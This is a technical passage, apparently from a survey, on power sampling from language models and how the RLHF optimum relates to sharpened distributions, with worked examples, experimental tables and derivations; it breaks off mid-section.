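At α = 1, correct samples have an average log-probability of −1.61 and wrong ones −3.26, because most wrong samples come from the 35 unlikely solutions. Mild sharpening nearly eliminates those. The main wrong solution left is the mode, which had probability 0.25 at α = 1, and further sharpening raises its probability relative to the correct solutions.

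### Evidence that correct answers are more probable

Huang and colleagues provide the broadest evidence that likelihood and correctness are correlated. They drew 50 responses to each question from seven models, including four Phi models and GPT-3.5, on six sets of questions in mathematics, logic and science. In every combination of model and task they examined, correct responses tended to have higher log-probabilities than wrong ones. For any log-probability threshold, the share of correct responses above it was at least as large as the share of wrong responses above it.

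This comparison pools responses to different questions, but the covariance identity concerns responses to the same question. Suppose every response to an easy question has a log-probability of −10 and is usually right, while every response to a hard question has a log-probability of −50 and is usually wrong. Correct responses would then be more probable on average, but sharpening would not improve accuracy on either question.

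Their selection experiment avoids this problem because it compares responses to the same question. Choosing the most probable of the 50 responses was more accurate than ordinary sampling for every model and task. It also beat greedy decoding on at least one task for each model, but not necessarily on all of them.

Huang and colleagues give two reasons why accuracy sometimes fell as the number of candidates grew. Some models, such as Llama-3.2-3B, performed too poorly for their probabilities to be a useful guide. In other cases, such as GPT-3.5 on school mathematics problems, the most probable responses were short and skipped the step-by-step reasoning.

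Tomihari and Sato found signs that selection can also go too far. They repeated their test, which selects the most likely of four responses, on MATH500 with two more models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3.5. The table shows percent accuracy before and after selection.

| Model | Ordinary samples | Likeliest of four | Power samples | Likeliest of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.8 | 68.0 | 71.4 | 74.2 |
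| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0 | 57.8 | 70.6 | 67.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 44.9 | 47.6 | 51.3 | 49.2 |

Selection improved the ordinary samples of all three models but made the power samples of two of them slightly worse. These drops of two or three points could be chance, since accuracy varied by 1.7 points between runs, but they would also be expected if the two models had already passed the point where higher likelihood helps.

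Tomihari and Sato also tested the identity with artificial rewards. They used a hash function to assign each response an arbitrary number, then combined it with random noise and the response's standardised log-probability. By varying the mixture, they could make the reward rise with likelihood, fall with it or be unrelated to it. The change in reward from power sampling was roughly proportional to the covariance between reward and log-probability. However, power sampling raises log-probability, so a reward built partly from it should change this way. The test confirms that the sampler moves in the expected direction, but provides no evidence about real correctness.

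As a control, power sampling was applied to a model with random weights. The average log-probability per token rose from −13.4 to −12.4, while accuracy on MATH500 stayed at zero. Higher likelihood alone is therefore not enough to produce correct answers. But accuracy could not fall below zero, so this control could not have detected any harm from sharpening.

### One bad response against a million good ones

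The power distribution can fail badly when there are many good responses and a single bad one is more probable than any of them. Suppose a model returns an empty response with probability 0.02. Otherwise it writes "The" and continues to one of a million equally likely good answers. An ordinary sample is therefore good 98% of the time.

At α = 2, the empty response has a weight of 0.02², or 0.0004. Each of the million good answers has a probability of 0.98 in a million, so their squared probabilities add up to 0.00000096. Sampling from the power distribution therefore produces the empty response about 99.8% of the time. Even at α = 1.4, the empty response is more likely than all the good answers combined.

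Temperature sampling at τ = 1/2 squares the first-token probabilities, 0.02 and 0.98, and renormalizes them. It therefore stops immediately only about 0.04% of the time, compared with 2% for the reference model. Here, token-level sharpening is much safer than sequence-level sharpening.

The power distribution favours the empty response for the same reason that it favoured "1066" in the Hastings example. It gives a token less weight when the token's probability is split among many continuations, whether those are confused attempts at a proof or good poems. Concentrated probability is therefore a more plausible sign of quality in arithmetic, where a sound method leads to one result, than in open-ended writing.

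Low temperature offers this protection only when the good answers share their early tokens. If the million answers were divided evenly among 1,000 first tokens, each token would have a probability of 0.00098. The empty response would then have a probability of about 29% at τ = 1/2, and still 99.8% under the power distribution.

A practical power sampler could hide this failure by stopping before it converges. Metropolis–Hastings with low-temperature rewrites would propose the empty response only about once in every 2,400 rewrites that start at the first token. It would always accept that proposal, and would then accept a return to a good answer only about once in a million attempts. A run of ten steps would almost always return a good answer, but a run long enough to converge would usually return the empty response, so a better sampler would give worse results for such a prompt.

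### Degenerate modes

Machine translation researchers found well before the current interest in power sampling that a real model's most probable output can be empty. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) used an exact search to find the most probable translation of each sentence in an English–German test set. For more than half of the sentences, that translation was empty. The usual approximate search produced reasonable translations partly because it failed to find the most probable one.

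Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argued that this problem comes more from relying on the mode, the single most probable translation, than from the model. The mode often has so little probability that it is nearly arbitrary, while the distribution as a whole reproduces many statistics of human translations well. They recommended using the whole distribution to choose a translation instead of searching for the mode.

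In a later reply, *MAP's Not Dead Yet* (2023), Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel pointed out that even a perfect model's most probable output can be bad. If a small share of the training examples contain the same useless output, that output may be more probable than any one of the many good alternatives, as in the example with a million answers. They found that the most probable output of a specified length was generally more fluent and relevant than the most probable output of any length, which suggests that excluding known kinds of degenerate output can make high-probability text more useful.

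Repetition is another kind of degenerate output, and it affects token-level methods too. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that searching for high-probability text often produced bland writing or repetitive loops. Greedy decoding can fall into the same loops, because each repetition of a phrase tends to make the next one more probable. Low temperature may therefore avoid an empty response but still produce a repetitive one.

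### Total likelihood and likelihood per token

The power distribution uses the total log-probability of a response, which falls with every token that is not certain. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 50-token response is 194 times as probable as a 100-token one. At α = 4, the ratio becomes about 1.4 billion.

A longer response can, however, be more probable than a shorter one. A 300-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 0.99 has a probability of about 0.049, while a 50-token response at 0.9 per token has a probability of about 0.005. A long calculation with predictable steps can therefore be more probable than a short but unusual answer.

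This helps explain why power samples in Karan and Du's MATH500 experiment were longer on average than ordinary ones. Average length can rise if many short responses are improbable, for example because they stop before finishing the solution. The sampler may also have stayed close to its low-temperature proposals, so these averages do not establish how long exact samples from the power distribution would be.

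Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens removes the automatic penalty for length, but it creates a different bias. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens with probability 0.9 each, and then can either stop or repeat itself for 200 more tokens with probability 0.99 each. (Leave out the end marker for simplicity.)

| Response | Total log-probability | Average per token |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after 50 tokens | −5.27 | −0.105 |
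| Repeats itself for 200 more | −7.28 | −0.029 |

Total log-probability favours short responses, while average log-probability per token favours repetitive ones. Huang and colleagues found that choosing responses by the average generally improved accuracy more than choosing by the total did. The power distribution doesn't adjust for length, so this result does not measure its effect. Tomihari and Sato prove their identity for the total but report averages in their experiments, so their results test the identity only indirectly.

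### More correct samples but worse votes

Sharpening can make a majority vote less accurate even when it makes a single sample more likely to be correct. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* attributes this to two problems it calls coverage mismatch and dose mismatch.

Coverage mismatch arises because a vote combines all the responses that give the same answer, whereas the power distribution sharpens each response separately. Suppose two solutions with probability 0.15 each lead to the correct answer, and one with probability 0.20 leads to a wrong answer. The remaining 0.50 is spread over 500 solutions that each give a different wrong answer. The correct answer has a total probability of 0.30, so it would win a vote over many sampled responses.

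At α = 4, the 500 unlikely solutions almost disappear. The correct answer rises to 39%, but the main wrong answer rises from 20% to 61%. A single sample is now more likely to be right, but a vote over many samples will almost certainly be wrong.

The paper finds the same pattern in one representative setting. Sharpening raised the average probability of a correct answer from 43.3% to 46.4%, but the correct answer's average lead over its strongest competitor fell from 13.2 percentage points to −7.2. Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k responses is correct, would not show this drop, because it does not depend on how the wrong responses are divided among answers.

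Dose mismatch means that the same exponent changes some problems far more than others. Moving from α = 1 to α = 4 multiplies the odds between two responses by e³, or about 20, if their log-probabilities differ by 1, and by e³⁰, or about 10¹³, if they differ by 10. For α close to 1, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the power distribution from the reference model is approximately

(α − 1)² / 2 · Var(log p)

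so a problem whose responses vary widely in log-probability gets much stronger sharpening than one whose responses are about equally probable.

The paper measured the effect on voting by drawing eight ordinary responses to each problem from three models. It compared an equal vote with one that weights each response by p(y)³. The exponent is 3 because the reference model already samples responses in proportion to p(y), so the extra factor gives p(y)⁴ overall. Programs have no short answer to count, so a method called ModeX chose the response most similar to the others. BigCodeBench contains programming problems, LiveAoPSBench olympiad mathematics, and PHYSICS university-level physics. The last column gives results for the paper's proposed repair.

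| Benchmark and model | One response | Equal vote | Power-weighted vote, α = 4 | SoftSat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench, Nemotron-4B | 17.5 | 24.4 | 22.5 | 24.6 |
| BigCodeBench, Qwen3.5-9B | 34.4 | 36.6 | 38.3 | 37.7 |
| BigCodeBench, Ministral-8B | 29.1 | 33.4 | 34.8 | 34.9 |
| LiveAoPSBench, Nemotron-4B | 21.5 | 34.1 | 15.7 | 33.1 |
| LiveAoPSBench, Qwen3.5-9B | 59.2 | 64.7 | 62.9 | 64.7 |
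| LiveAoPSBench, Ministral-8B | 44.2 | 50.2 | 46.4 | 51.6 |
| PHYSICS, Nemotron-4B | 18.9 | 23.9 | 16.9 | 23.6 |
| PHYSICS, Qwen3.5-9B | 69.4 | 72.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
| PHYSICS, Ministral-8B | 36.0 | 43.2 | 39.3 | 43.7 |

Power weighting did worse than the equal vote in seven of the nine cases, including all six in mathematics and physics. The largest loss was 18.5 points. Power weighting still did better than a single ordinary response in seven cases, and did worse only for Nemotron in mathematics and physics. The seven gains fit Huang and colleagues' evidence that likelihood carries some information about correctness.

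These figures do not show how a vote among true samples from the power distribution would perform. With only eight candidates, one response can easily receive almost all the weight, since a lead of 2 in log-probability makes its vote about 400 times as large. The weighted vote then amounts to little more than choosing the most probable response, and it may favour short responses for the reasons already given. The theoretical guarantee in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* is only that the weighted vote approaches a vote among true power samples as the number of responses grows.

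The paper does include a check against repeated power sampling, on 1,118 multi-step reasoning questions. A weighted vote among eight candidates from one run of sequential Monte Carlo gave the same answer as a vote among eight separate runs 99.55% of the time. But that sampler had already steered its candidates towards the power distribution, while the main experiment used ordinary samples, so the check provides little evidence about whether eight ordinary samples are enough.

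The proposed repair, Relative-Rank SoftSat, replaces each response's log-probability with its rank among the responses to the same problem. If u is the share of responses that are no more probable than this one, the response gets a weight of

exp(β · [1 − (1 − min(u/m, 1))²])

before a final rescaling. The experiments used β = 1 and m = 0.75. Using ranks makes the strength of the adjustment similar for every problem, which addresses dose mismatch. The weight also stops rising once u reaches 0.75, so that no single response can dominate the vote.

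SoftSat beat the equal vote in five cases, tied in one and lost in three, with differences between −1.0 and +1.5 points. It avoids the large losses mainly because it sharpens very little. With eight responses and the paper's settings, the most probable response counts about one and a half times as much as the least probable. SoftSat is therefore a small correction to majority voting rather than a closer approximation to the power distribution.

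*Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the power sampler but changes how it discards candidates and chooses an answer. It limits how unequal the weights can become, whereas *Power-SMC* resets them all to be equal, so it keeps more of the original candidates. It then merges identical responses and chooses the answer that appears in the largest number of distinct responses, using the weights only to break ties.

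This matched or beat *Power-SMC* in 14 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 10.6 points. Ahmadi and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to the vote, and say more correct candidates survive because of the new resampling rule. Sequence probabilities may be useful for generating candidates even where they are a poor way to choose the final answer.

### No single exponent suits every problem

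The covariance can differ between prompts, so the best exponent can too. Xiao and colleagues tested five exponents on 20 randomly chosen MATH500 problems, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Karan and Du's sampler. On one problem, accuracy was highest only at α = 16, the largest value tested. On another, it was already 100% at α = 2, and on several it was highest in between.

They then compared each fixed exponent with an ideal rule that uses the best of the five exponents for each problem. The best fixed choice, α = 2, fell short of this rule by 13 percentage points on average, and α = 4 fell short by 17. These gaps are probably overestimates. Each accuracy is estimated from only 16 samples per random seed, and the highest of five noisy estimates tends to be high partly by luck. The samples may also be far from the power distribution at large exponents.

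A fixed exponent can still look safe when accuracy is averaged over many problems. Karan and Du found that average accuracy changed little for α of 2 or more, which could happen if further sharpening raised accuracy on some problems and lowered it by similar amounts on others.

Xiao and colleagues propose Adaptive Power Sampling to adjust α for each problem without using the correct answer. The method draws several responses at the current α and measures how often each one's answer agrees with the others. It raises α if the answers with more agreement tend to have higher log-probabilities, and reduces α if they tend to have lower ones. In effect, it estimates the covariance in the identity, with agreement in place of correctness.

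On MATH500, the method scored 81.4% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 74.8% for power sampling at α = 4. This comparison does not isolate the benefit of adapting α, because the adaptive method ends with a majority vote, while the 74.8% is Karan and Du's result for a single response. Ji and colleagues' majority vote among 16 ordinary responses from the same model scored 78.9%. A fairer test would compare adaptive and fixed exponents with the same number of samples and the same vote.

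Most responses can also agree on a wrong answer because of a common misconception. If those responses are more probable than the correct ones, the method will raise α and make the mistake more frequent.

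## What the RLHF objective implies about the form of the tuned policy

Power sampling sharpens the reference model by design. RLHF instead maximises a reward while penalising departures from the reference model. The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that depends on the reward. This sharpens the reference model only if the reward rises with the response's probability under that model.

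### The optimal policy

For a single prompt, define

π\*(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z_r, where Z_r = Σₛ p(s) · exp(r(s)/β)

Solving this for the reward gives r(y) = β log π\*(y) − β log p(y) + β log Z_r. Substituting that into the RLHF objective cancels the terms in p and leaves

E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ p) = β log Z_r − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the only optimum.

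The optimal policy gives positive probability to every response that the reference model can produce. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains why. If π gives such a response zero probability, moving a small probability ε onto it lowers the penalty by about βε log(1/ε), while any loss of reward is only proportional to ε, so the objective increases when ε is small enough.

In the earlier A and B example, suppose B1 earns a reward of 1 and the other two responses earn 0. With β = 0.5, the factor exp(r/β) for B1 is e², or about 7.39.

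| Response | p(y) | Reward | p(y) · exp(r/β) | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.137 |
| B1 | 0.3 | 1 | 2.217 | 0.760 |
| B2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.103 |

A1 and B2 have the same reward, so tuning leaves A1 4/3 times as probable as B2. The power distribution with α = 4 would have made it 3.16 times as probable. The reference model enters the optimum with an exponent of one, whatever the value of β. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the optimum for very small β is the reference model restricted to its correct responses, with their relative probabilities unchanged.

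The optimal policy π\* is the power distribution exactly when the reward is r(y) = β(α − 1) log p(y), plus any constant. Any policy π that gives some probability to every response the reference model can produce is optimal for the reward β log(π(y)/p(y)), so the objective alone barely constrains the form of the tuned policy. Whether RLHF sharpens the reference model depends on the reward and on how training departs from the optimum.

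### The next-token form

A language model has to produce the optimal policy one token at a time. Let G(w) be the average of exp(r/β) over the complete responses that the reference model would write after the text w. Adding up π\* over all continuations gives

π\*(v | w) = p(v | w) · G(wv) / G(w)

In the example, G is 1 after A and (7.39 + 1)/2, or 4.19, after B. As first tokens, A therefore has a weight of 0.4 × 1 and B has a weight of 0.6 × 4.19, which gives B a probability of 86%.

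G averages the exponentiated rewards, which differs from exponentiating the average reward. Suppose β = 0.1, one token always leads to a reward of 0.5, and another leads to a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. Both tokens have the same average reward, but G is 74 times as large after the second. Taking the second token carries little risk for the tuned policy, because it will almost always go on to choose the better continuation.

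Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q\**, reach the same policy through the theory of reinforcement learning, where the text so far is a state and the next token is an action. Their value function V\*(w) equals β log G(w) when the whole reward arrives at the end of the response. The formula above then becomes

β log [π\*(v | w) / p(v | w)] = V\*(wv) − V\*(w)

so the change in a token's log-probability measures how much the token improves the prospects for the rest of the response. They use this to analyse Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without fitting a separate reward model. DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, and their result explains how it can credit individual tokens even though people compare complete responses.

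*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) uses a simpler but less accurate rule for looking ahead. It scores each token by the average reward that would follow if the reference model wrote the rest, and penalises divergence only at the current token. In the example with β = 0.1, this rule would give the safe token and the risky token the same score.

### Log-probability as the reward

When the reward is log p(y), exp(r/β) equals p(y)^(1/β), and the optimum is proportional to p(y)^(1+1/β). This is the power distribution with

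α = 1 + 1/β

as Tomihari and Sato prove in their Corollary 1. Huang and colleagues had studied the same objective as a way for a model to improve itself without outside feedback. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put the usual values of β in RLHF and DPO between 0.01 and 0.1, which would mean exponents between 11 and 101 if log p(y) were the entire reward.

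Now consider a short-sighted learner. At each step it receives log p(v | w) as the reward for token v, pays β times the divergence of its next-token distribution from the reference model's, and ignores everything that comes later. The same algebra applies to each step separately, so its optimum is

q(v | w) = p(v | w)^(1+1/β) / Σᵤ p(u | w)^(1+1/β)

This is token-level temperature with τ = β/(1 + β). *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) gives the general solution for a token score with its own penalty, including a separate normaliser for each prefix. *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* (2026) notes that when the scores come from the model's own logits, the solution amounts to temperature scaling.

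Over a complete response, the short-sighted learner's rewards add up to log p(y), the same total as before, but it considers only the immediate reward when choosing each token. In the A and B example, choosing B commits the learner to a reward of log 0.5, or −0.69, at the second token. A learner that maximises the total takes this loss into account at the first token and, with β = 1/3 (so α = 4), starts with A 61% of the time. The short-sighted learner ignores the loss and starts with A 16% of the time.

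When the reward is log p(y), the rule from *Controlled Decoding* gives token v the weight p(v | w)^α · exp((1 − α)H), where H is the Shannon entropy of the continuations after v, because the average future reward after v is −H. The power distribution has the same formula with Rényi entropy in place of Shannon entropy. The rule and the power distribution agree on the first token in the A and B example, because B's continuations are equally likely, but they can disagree sharply elsewhere. An earlier example compared a token with ten continuations, one of which has probability 0.7, to a rival with two equally likely ones. At α = 4, switching from low temperature to the power distribution nearly doubles the odds of the token with ten continuations, while switching from low temperature to the rule based on average reward cuts them to less than a fifth.

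### A per-token penalty with a sequence-level optimum

RLHF software usually computes the divergence penalty token by token, which might suggest that the optimum is a token-level one. It is not, because the penalties add up to the divergence between complete responses. By the chain rule,

log [π(y) / p(y)] = Σₜ log [π(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) / p(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁)]

and averaging both sides over responses drawn from π gives KL(π ‖ p) on the left. Rafailov and colleagues describe the standard arrangement, in which each token contributes β log p(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) and the learned reward arrives with the last token. As long as the learner maximises the sum over the response, it has the same optimum as before.

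Discounting would change this. Reinforcement learning often multiplies rewards t steps in the future by γᵗ, with γ below one, so later rewards count for less. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) states that the token penalties are equivalent to a penalty on whole sequences when γ = 1. At γ = 0, the learner considers only the current token. The table shows how the choice of first token changes between these extremes in the A and B example, with log p(v | w) as the reward for each token and β = 1/3.

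| Discount γ | Chance of starting with A |
|---|---|
| 0 (token-level temperature) | 0.165 |
| 0.5 | 0.358 |
| 0.9 | 0.562 |
| 1 (power distribution) | 0.612 |

Even with a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward 50 tokens away would be scaled by 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005, so the end of a long response would have almost no effect on earlier token choices. Rafailov and colleagues note that RLHF typically does not use discounting, so the sequence-level optimum is the relevant one.

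### The typicality model

Nobody sets out to use log p(y) as the reward in RLHF, but it enters through the typicality bonus that Zhang and colleagues propose. Their full model of the learned reward is

r(y) = r_true(y) + λ log p(y) + ε

where r_true is the real quality of the response and ε is a noise term that depends only on the prompt. Substituting this into the optimal policy gives

π\*(y) ∝ p(y)^(1+λ/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

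The noise term multiplies every response by the same number, so it cancels in the normaliser.

Zhang and colleagues require only that the responses be approximately equal in true quality for a power distribution to emerge, but how close they must be depends on β. At β = 0.1, a difference of 0.5 in true reward multiplies the odds between two responses by e⁵, or about 148. The model therefore applies best to requests with many equally good answers, such as requests for jokes or stories. In mathematics the second factor matters much more, because it separates right answers from wrong ones.

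To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate each response for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. They then fitted a logistic regression that uses the difference in the two responses' log-likelihoods under an untuned model to predict which was rated more helpful. The coefficient, their estimate of λ, was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of about 0.07. A response's predicted chance of being rated more helpful was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when the difference was one standard deviation above average than when it was one below. A regression on all 28,283 pairs that adjusted for correctness gave coefficients of 0.46 and 0.49.

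In four preference datasets, five untuned models assigned a higher probability to the preferred response between 51.6% and 61.7% of the time, where chance would give 50%. This comparison does not control for quality, and GPT-4, rather than people, supplied the judgements in one dataset.

The regression is better evidence, but a positive coefficient doesn't necessarily mean that annotators are biased. Clear writing is often both more predictable and more helpful, even among responses matched on correctness. Length could also contribute to the coefficient, because tokens late in a long response are often easier to predict and annotators may prefer longer answers.

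### How large the exponent would be

The estimates of 0.57 and 0.65 cannot go directly into the formula for the exponent, because the formula uses the total log-probability of a response. The appendix to Zhang and colleagues' paper defines the regression variable as the difference in average log-likelihood per token.

The reported results confirm this scale. With the Llama model, a difference of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of winning by 1.42. The log of 1.42 is about 0.35, and dividing that by the coefficient of 0.57 gives a standard deviation of about 0.62 nats. That is plausible for a difference in per-token averages but far too small for a difference in totals between long responses. The calculation also shows that the coefficient is per nat rather than per standard deviation.

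A coefficient of 0.57 on total log-probability would imply an implausibly strong preference for shorter responses. If two responses were otherwise equal but one had 100 extra tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5, its total would be 50 lower and its reward 28.5 lower. Annotators would then prefer the shorter response by odds of more than a trillion to one.

For responses of n tokens, a bonus of 0.57 times the average log-probability is the same as 0.57/n times the total. The exponent is therefore 1 + 0.57/(nβ), which depends heavily on length.

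| Tokens in the response | Exponent at β = 0.1 | Exponent at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 58 |
| 20 | 1.29 | 3.9 |
| 200 | 1.03 | 1.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.006 | 1.06 |

At β = 0.1, using the coefficient without conversion would give an exponent of 6.7 for every response. The conversion makes a large difference for long responses. If two 200-token responses differ by 10 in total log-probability, an exponent of 6.7 multiplies the odds between them by an extra e⁵⁷, while the exponent of 1.03 that the conversion gives multiplies them by an extra factor of about 1.3.

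The exponent varies with response length, so when responses to the same prompt differ in length, the tuned policy is no longer a power distribution, even if all the responses are equally good. Unlike a typicality bonus on the total, a bonus on the average doesn't automatically favour short responses.

The fitted bias could still sharpen very short answers considerably. One of Zhang and colleagues' examples is naming a US state, which may take only a token or two. But HelpSteer does not test whether the same coefficient applies to answers that short. The estimate for long responses gives little support for strong sharpening of stories or essays.

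### Why this is not ordinary temperature scaling

Zhang and colleagues' comparison with temperature scaling holds only for a temperature applied to complete responses. Sharpening complete responses never increases entropy, but lowering the token temperature can. With equal true rewards and an exponent of 2, the tuned policy in the A and B example has an entropy of 1.058, compared with 1.089 for the reference model. Sampling the reference model at the matching token temperature of 1/2 raises the entropy to 1.097, because it lowers the probability of A1 and brings the probabilities of the three responses closer together. Mattei and Loureiro give another two-token example, in which the entropy falls, rises and falls again as the temperature decreases.

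The distinction also matters for undoing the sharpening by raising the tuned model's temperature. With an exponent of 4 and equal true rewards, the tuned policy is the power distribution from the A and B example. In that example, a token temperature of 4 lowered the probability of starting with A only to 53%, while the reference model's is 40%. No higher temperature would lower it to 40%, because temperature doesn't change which token is more likely, so A's probability stays above 50%.

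### Controlling diversity during training

Slocum and colleagues change the RLHF objective so that training applies a temperature to complete responses. The divergence penalty combines two terms:

KL(π ‖ p) = −E_π[log p(y)] − H(π)

The first discourages responses that the reference model finds unlikely, and the second rewards entropy, written H(π). Standard RLHF gives both terms the weight β. If the entropy term has a different weight η (Slocum and colleagues write α), the optimum becomes

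π(y) ∝ p(y)^(β/η) · exp(r(y)/η)

This policy equals the standard optimum raised to the power β/η and normalised once, so η/β acts as a temperature for complete responses. This is a second way for the reference model to get an exponent other than one, even when the reward is unrelated to typicality. Setting η below β sharpens the reference model. Slocum and colleagues set η above β to make tuned models more diverse.

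They trained versions of Mistral-7B with this objective and compared them with a DPO-trained version sampled at higher token temperatures. In one test, the models wrote two-sentence stories about a doctor and a family member. At a token temperature of 1.4, the DPO model's stories became more varied but included many non-words. A model trained with η/β = 2 achieved a similar increase in variety with much less damage to the text. Their method gave a better trade-off than token temperature on all nine combinations of diversity and quality measures. On the hardest GSM8K problems, with 128 attempts at each, it outperformed the DPO model by 10% at ordinary temperature and by 4% at raised temperature.

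These results show the benefits of training with more entropy, but they probably don't show how the exact optimum behaves. The effect described by the Rényi identity reverses for exponents below one, so flattening the distribution over complete responses favours tokens with less certain continuations. A nonsense token may have very many unlikely continuations, so an exact sequence-level temperature of 2 could produce more nonsense than a token-level temperature of 2. The models may have stayed coherent because they were trained on pairs of ordinary responses, which did little to shift probability onto nonsense.

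In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) replaced the divergence penalty with an entropy bonus, which in theory makes the tuned policy match the proportions of people's preferences. They found that the resulting policy does not produce natural language, so they applied the bonus only to responses above a chosen probability under the reference model and kept the ordinary penalty for the rest.

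### Losing diversity without sharpening the reference model

A tuned model can become much less diverse even when the reference model's probabilities enter with an exponent of one. In the usual model of preferences, the odds that people prefer one response to another equal the exponential of the difference in reward. Dividing the reward by β therefore raises those odds to the power 1/β. Slocum and colleagues give an example in which 80% of people prefer one of two responses. If the reference model gives both responses the same probability, RLHF with β = 0.1 turns odds of 4 to 1 into 4¹⁰ to 1, so the tuned policy produces the majority's preferred response 99.9999% of the time. All of the sharpening in this example is of the distribution of human preferences.

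Xiao, Li and colleagues examine a different source of imbalance. For two responses y and y′, the optimum satisfies

π\*(y) / π\*(y′) = [p(y) / p(y′)] · exp((r(y) − r(y′))/β)

At β = 1, the second factor matches people's preferences exactly, but the reference model's odds still multiply it. Suppose the reference model makes y nine times as likely as y′, while 70% of people prefer y′. When the tuned policy produces one of the two, it still produces y 79% of the time. If the reference model almost never produces y′, the tuned policy will almost never produce it either, unless its reward is much higher. Xiao, Li and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse. They argue that stopping training early does not remove the bias, because the training target is itself biased.

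They looked for preference collapse by drawing two responses to each prompt and comparing their probabilities under the reference model. With both Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, one response usually had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suggest that differences in length are partly responsible, because the probability of a response shrinks with every added token.

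Such lopsided pairs are weak evidence that minority views disappear. Two ordinary samples from the same model can differ by 10 in log-probability, which makes one about 22,000 times as probable as the other, even if both are rare. A view with thousands of possible phrasings can also appear often even if each phrasing is very unlikely. To find out whether a view has disappeared, one has to add up the probabilities of all responses that express it.

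### Why real training may miss the optimum

The formula for π\* assumes that training can produce any distribution over responses to each prompt. A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so changing one response's probability also changes others. It also learns from a limited number of samples. If it never generates a particular high-reward response during training, it gets no direct signal to make that response more likely.

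Many algorithms also approximate the target itself. Policy mirror descent trains in rounds, penalising departures from the previous round's policy rather than from the original reference model. With a fixed reward and exact updates, T rounds would give a policy proportional to p(y) · exp(T · r(y)/β). The reward's influence would grow each round, while the exponent on p stayed at one. But *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) points out that the exact update is infeasible because it requires a normaliser over all responses. One practical method replaces β times the logarithm of the normaliser with the average reward.

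This replacement can be far from exact. Suppose half of a model's responses are correct, with a reward of 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones, and β = 0.1. The exact quantity is 0.93, but the average reward is 0.5. With 0.5, the target probabilities add up to about 74 instead of 1. No policy can match them, so training produces a compromise that need not have the form of π\*. The paper describes the effect as an additional, implicit form of regularisation.

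Without a divergence penalty, the objective determines the form of the tuned policy even less. If several responses share the highest reward, any division of probability among them is optimal, and the details of the algorithm determine which one the model reaches. Tomihari and Sato cite an analysis of GRPO which found that the algorithm preferentially reinforces responses that are already probable. Such a bias could sharpen the reference model even if the reward were unrelated to log p(y).

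## Do tuned models look like power distributions?

The RLHF objective does not determine the form of the tuned policy. Anyone who can run both the tuned model and its reference model can narrow it down by comparing the probabilities they give to the same text, because different accounts of tuning imply different relations between those probabilities.

### What each account predicts

If tuning acts like a lower token temperature, then after every prefix w the two models' next-token log-probabilities lie on a straight line:

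log π(v | w) = α log p(v | w) − log z(w)

The slope is α at every position, and the ranking of the next tokens never changes.

If tuning produces the power distribution, the straight line relates complete responses instead:

log π(y) = α log p(y) − log Z_α

Next tokens then depend on what can follow them. Write H(v) for the order-α Rényi entropy of the continuations after token v. Rearranging the exact next-token formula gives

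log [π(v | w) / p(v | w)] = (α − 1) · [log p(v | w) − H(v)] + constant

where the constant is the same for every candidate token. If the reference model finds two tokens equally likely, the tuned policy should prefer the one with the more concentrated continuations.

A reward with no typicality bonus predicts neither pattern. Its optimal policy satisfies

log π(y) = log p(y) + r(y)/β − log Z_r

so log p(y) has a coefficient of one, and the reward moves responses off the line. Two responses with the same probability under the reference model can end up far apart if people prefer one of them. The power distribution always keeps such responses equal.

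In the A and B example, even the signs of the predictions differ. The table gives the slope of a least-squares fit of log π against log p. In the last row, the reward is 1 for B1 and 0 for the other responses.

| How the tuned policy arises | Slope across first tokens | Slope across complete responses |
|---|---|---|
| Token temperature, τ = 1/4 | 4.0 | −3.2 |
| Power distribution, α = 4 | −1.1 | 4.0 |
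| Reward for B1, β = 0.5 | 4.5 | −2.5 |

Rewarding B1 gives a first-token slope that looks like strong sharpening, but only because B1 happens to begin with the likelier token. Rewarding A1 instead would give a slope of −3.9, so a slope above one on a single prompt is not evidence of sharpening.

### A regression over whole responses

A proper test would draw several hundred responses to each prompt, some from each model. One run of each model over a response gives log p(y) and log π(y), with no need to know Z_α. The next step is to fit, for each prompt separately,

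log π(y) = a · log p(y) + b · S(y) + constant

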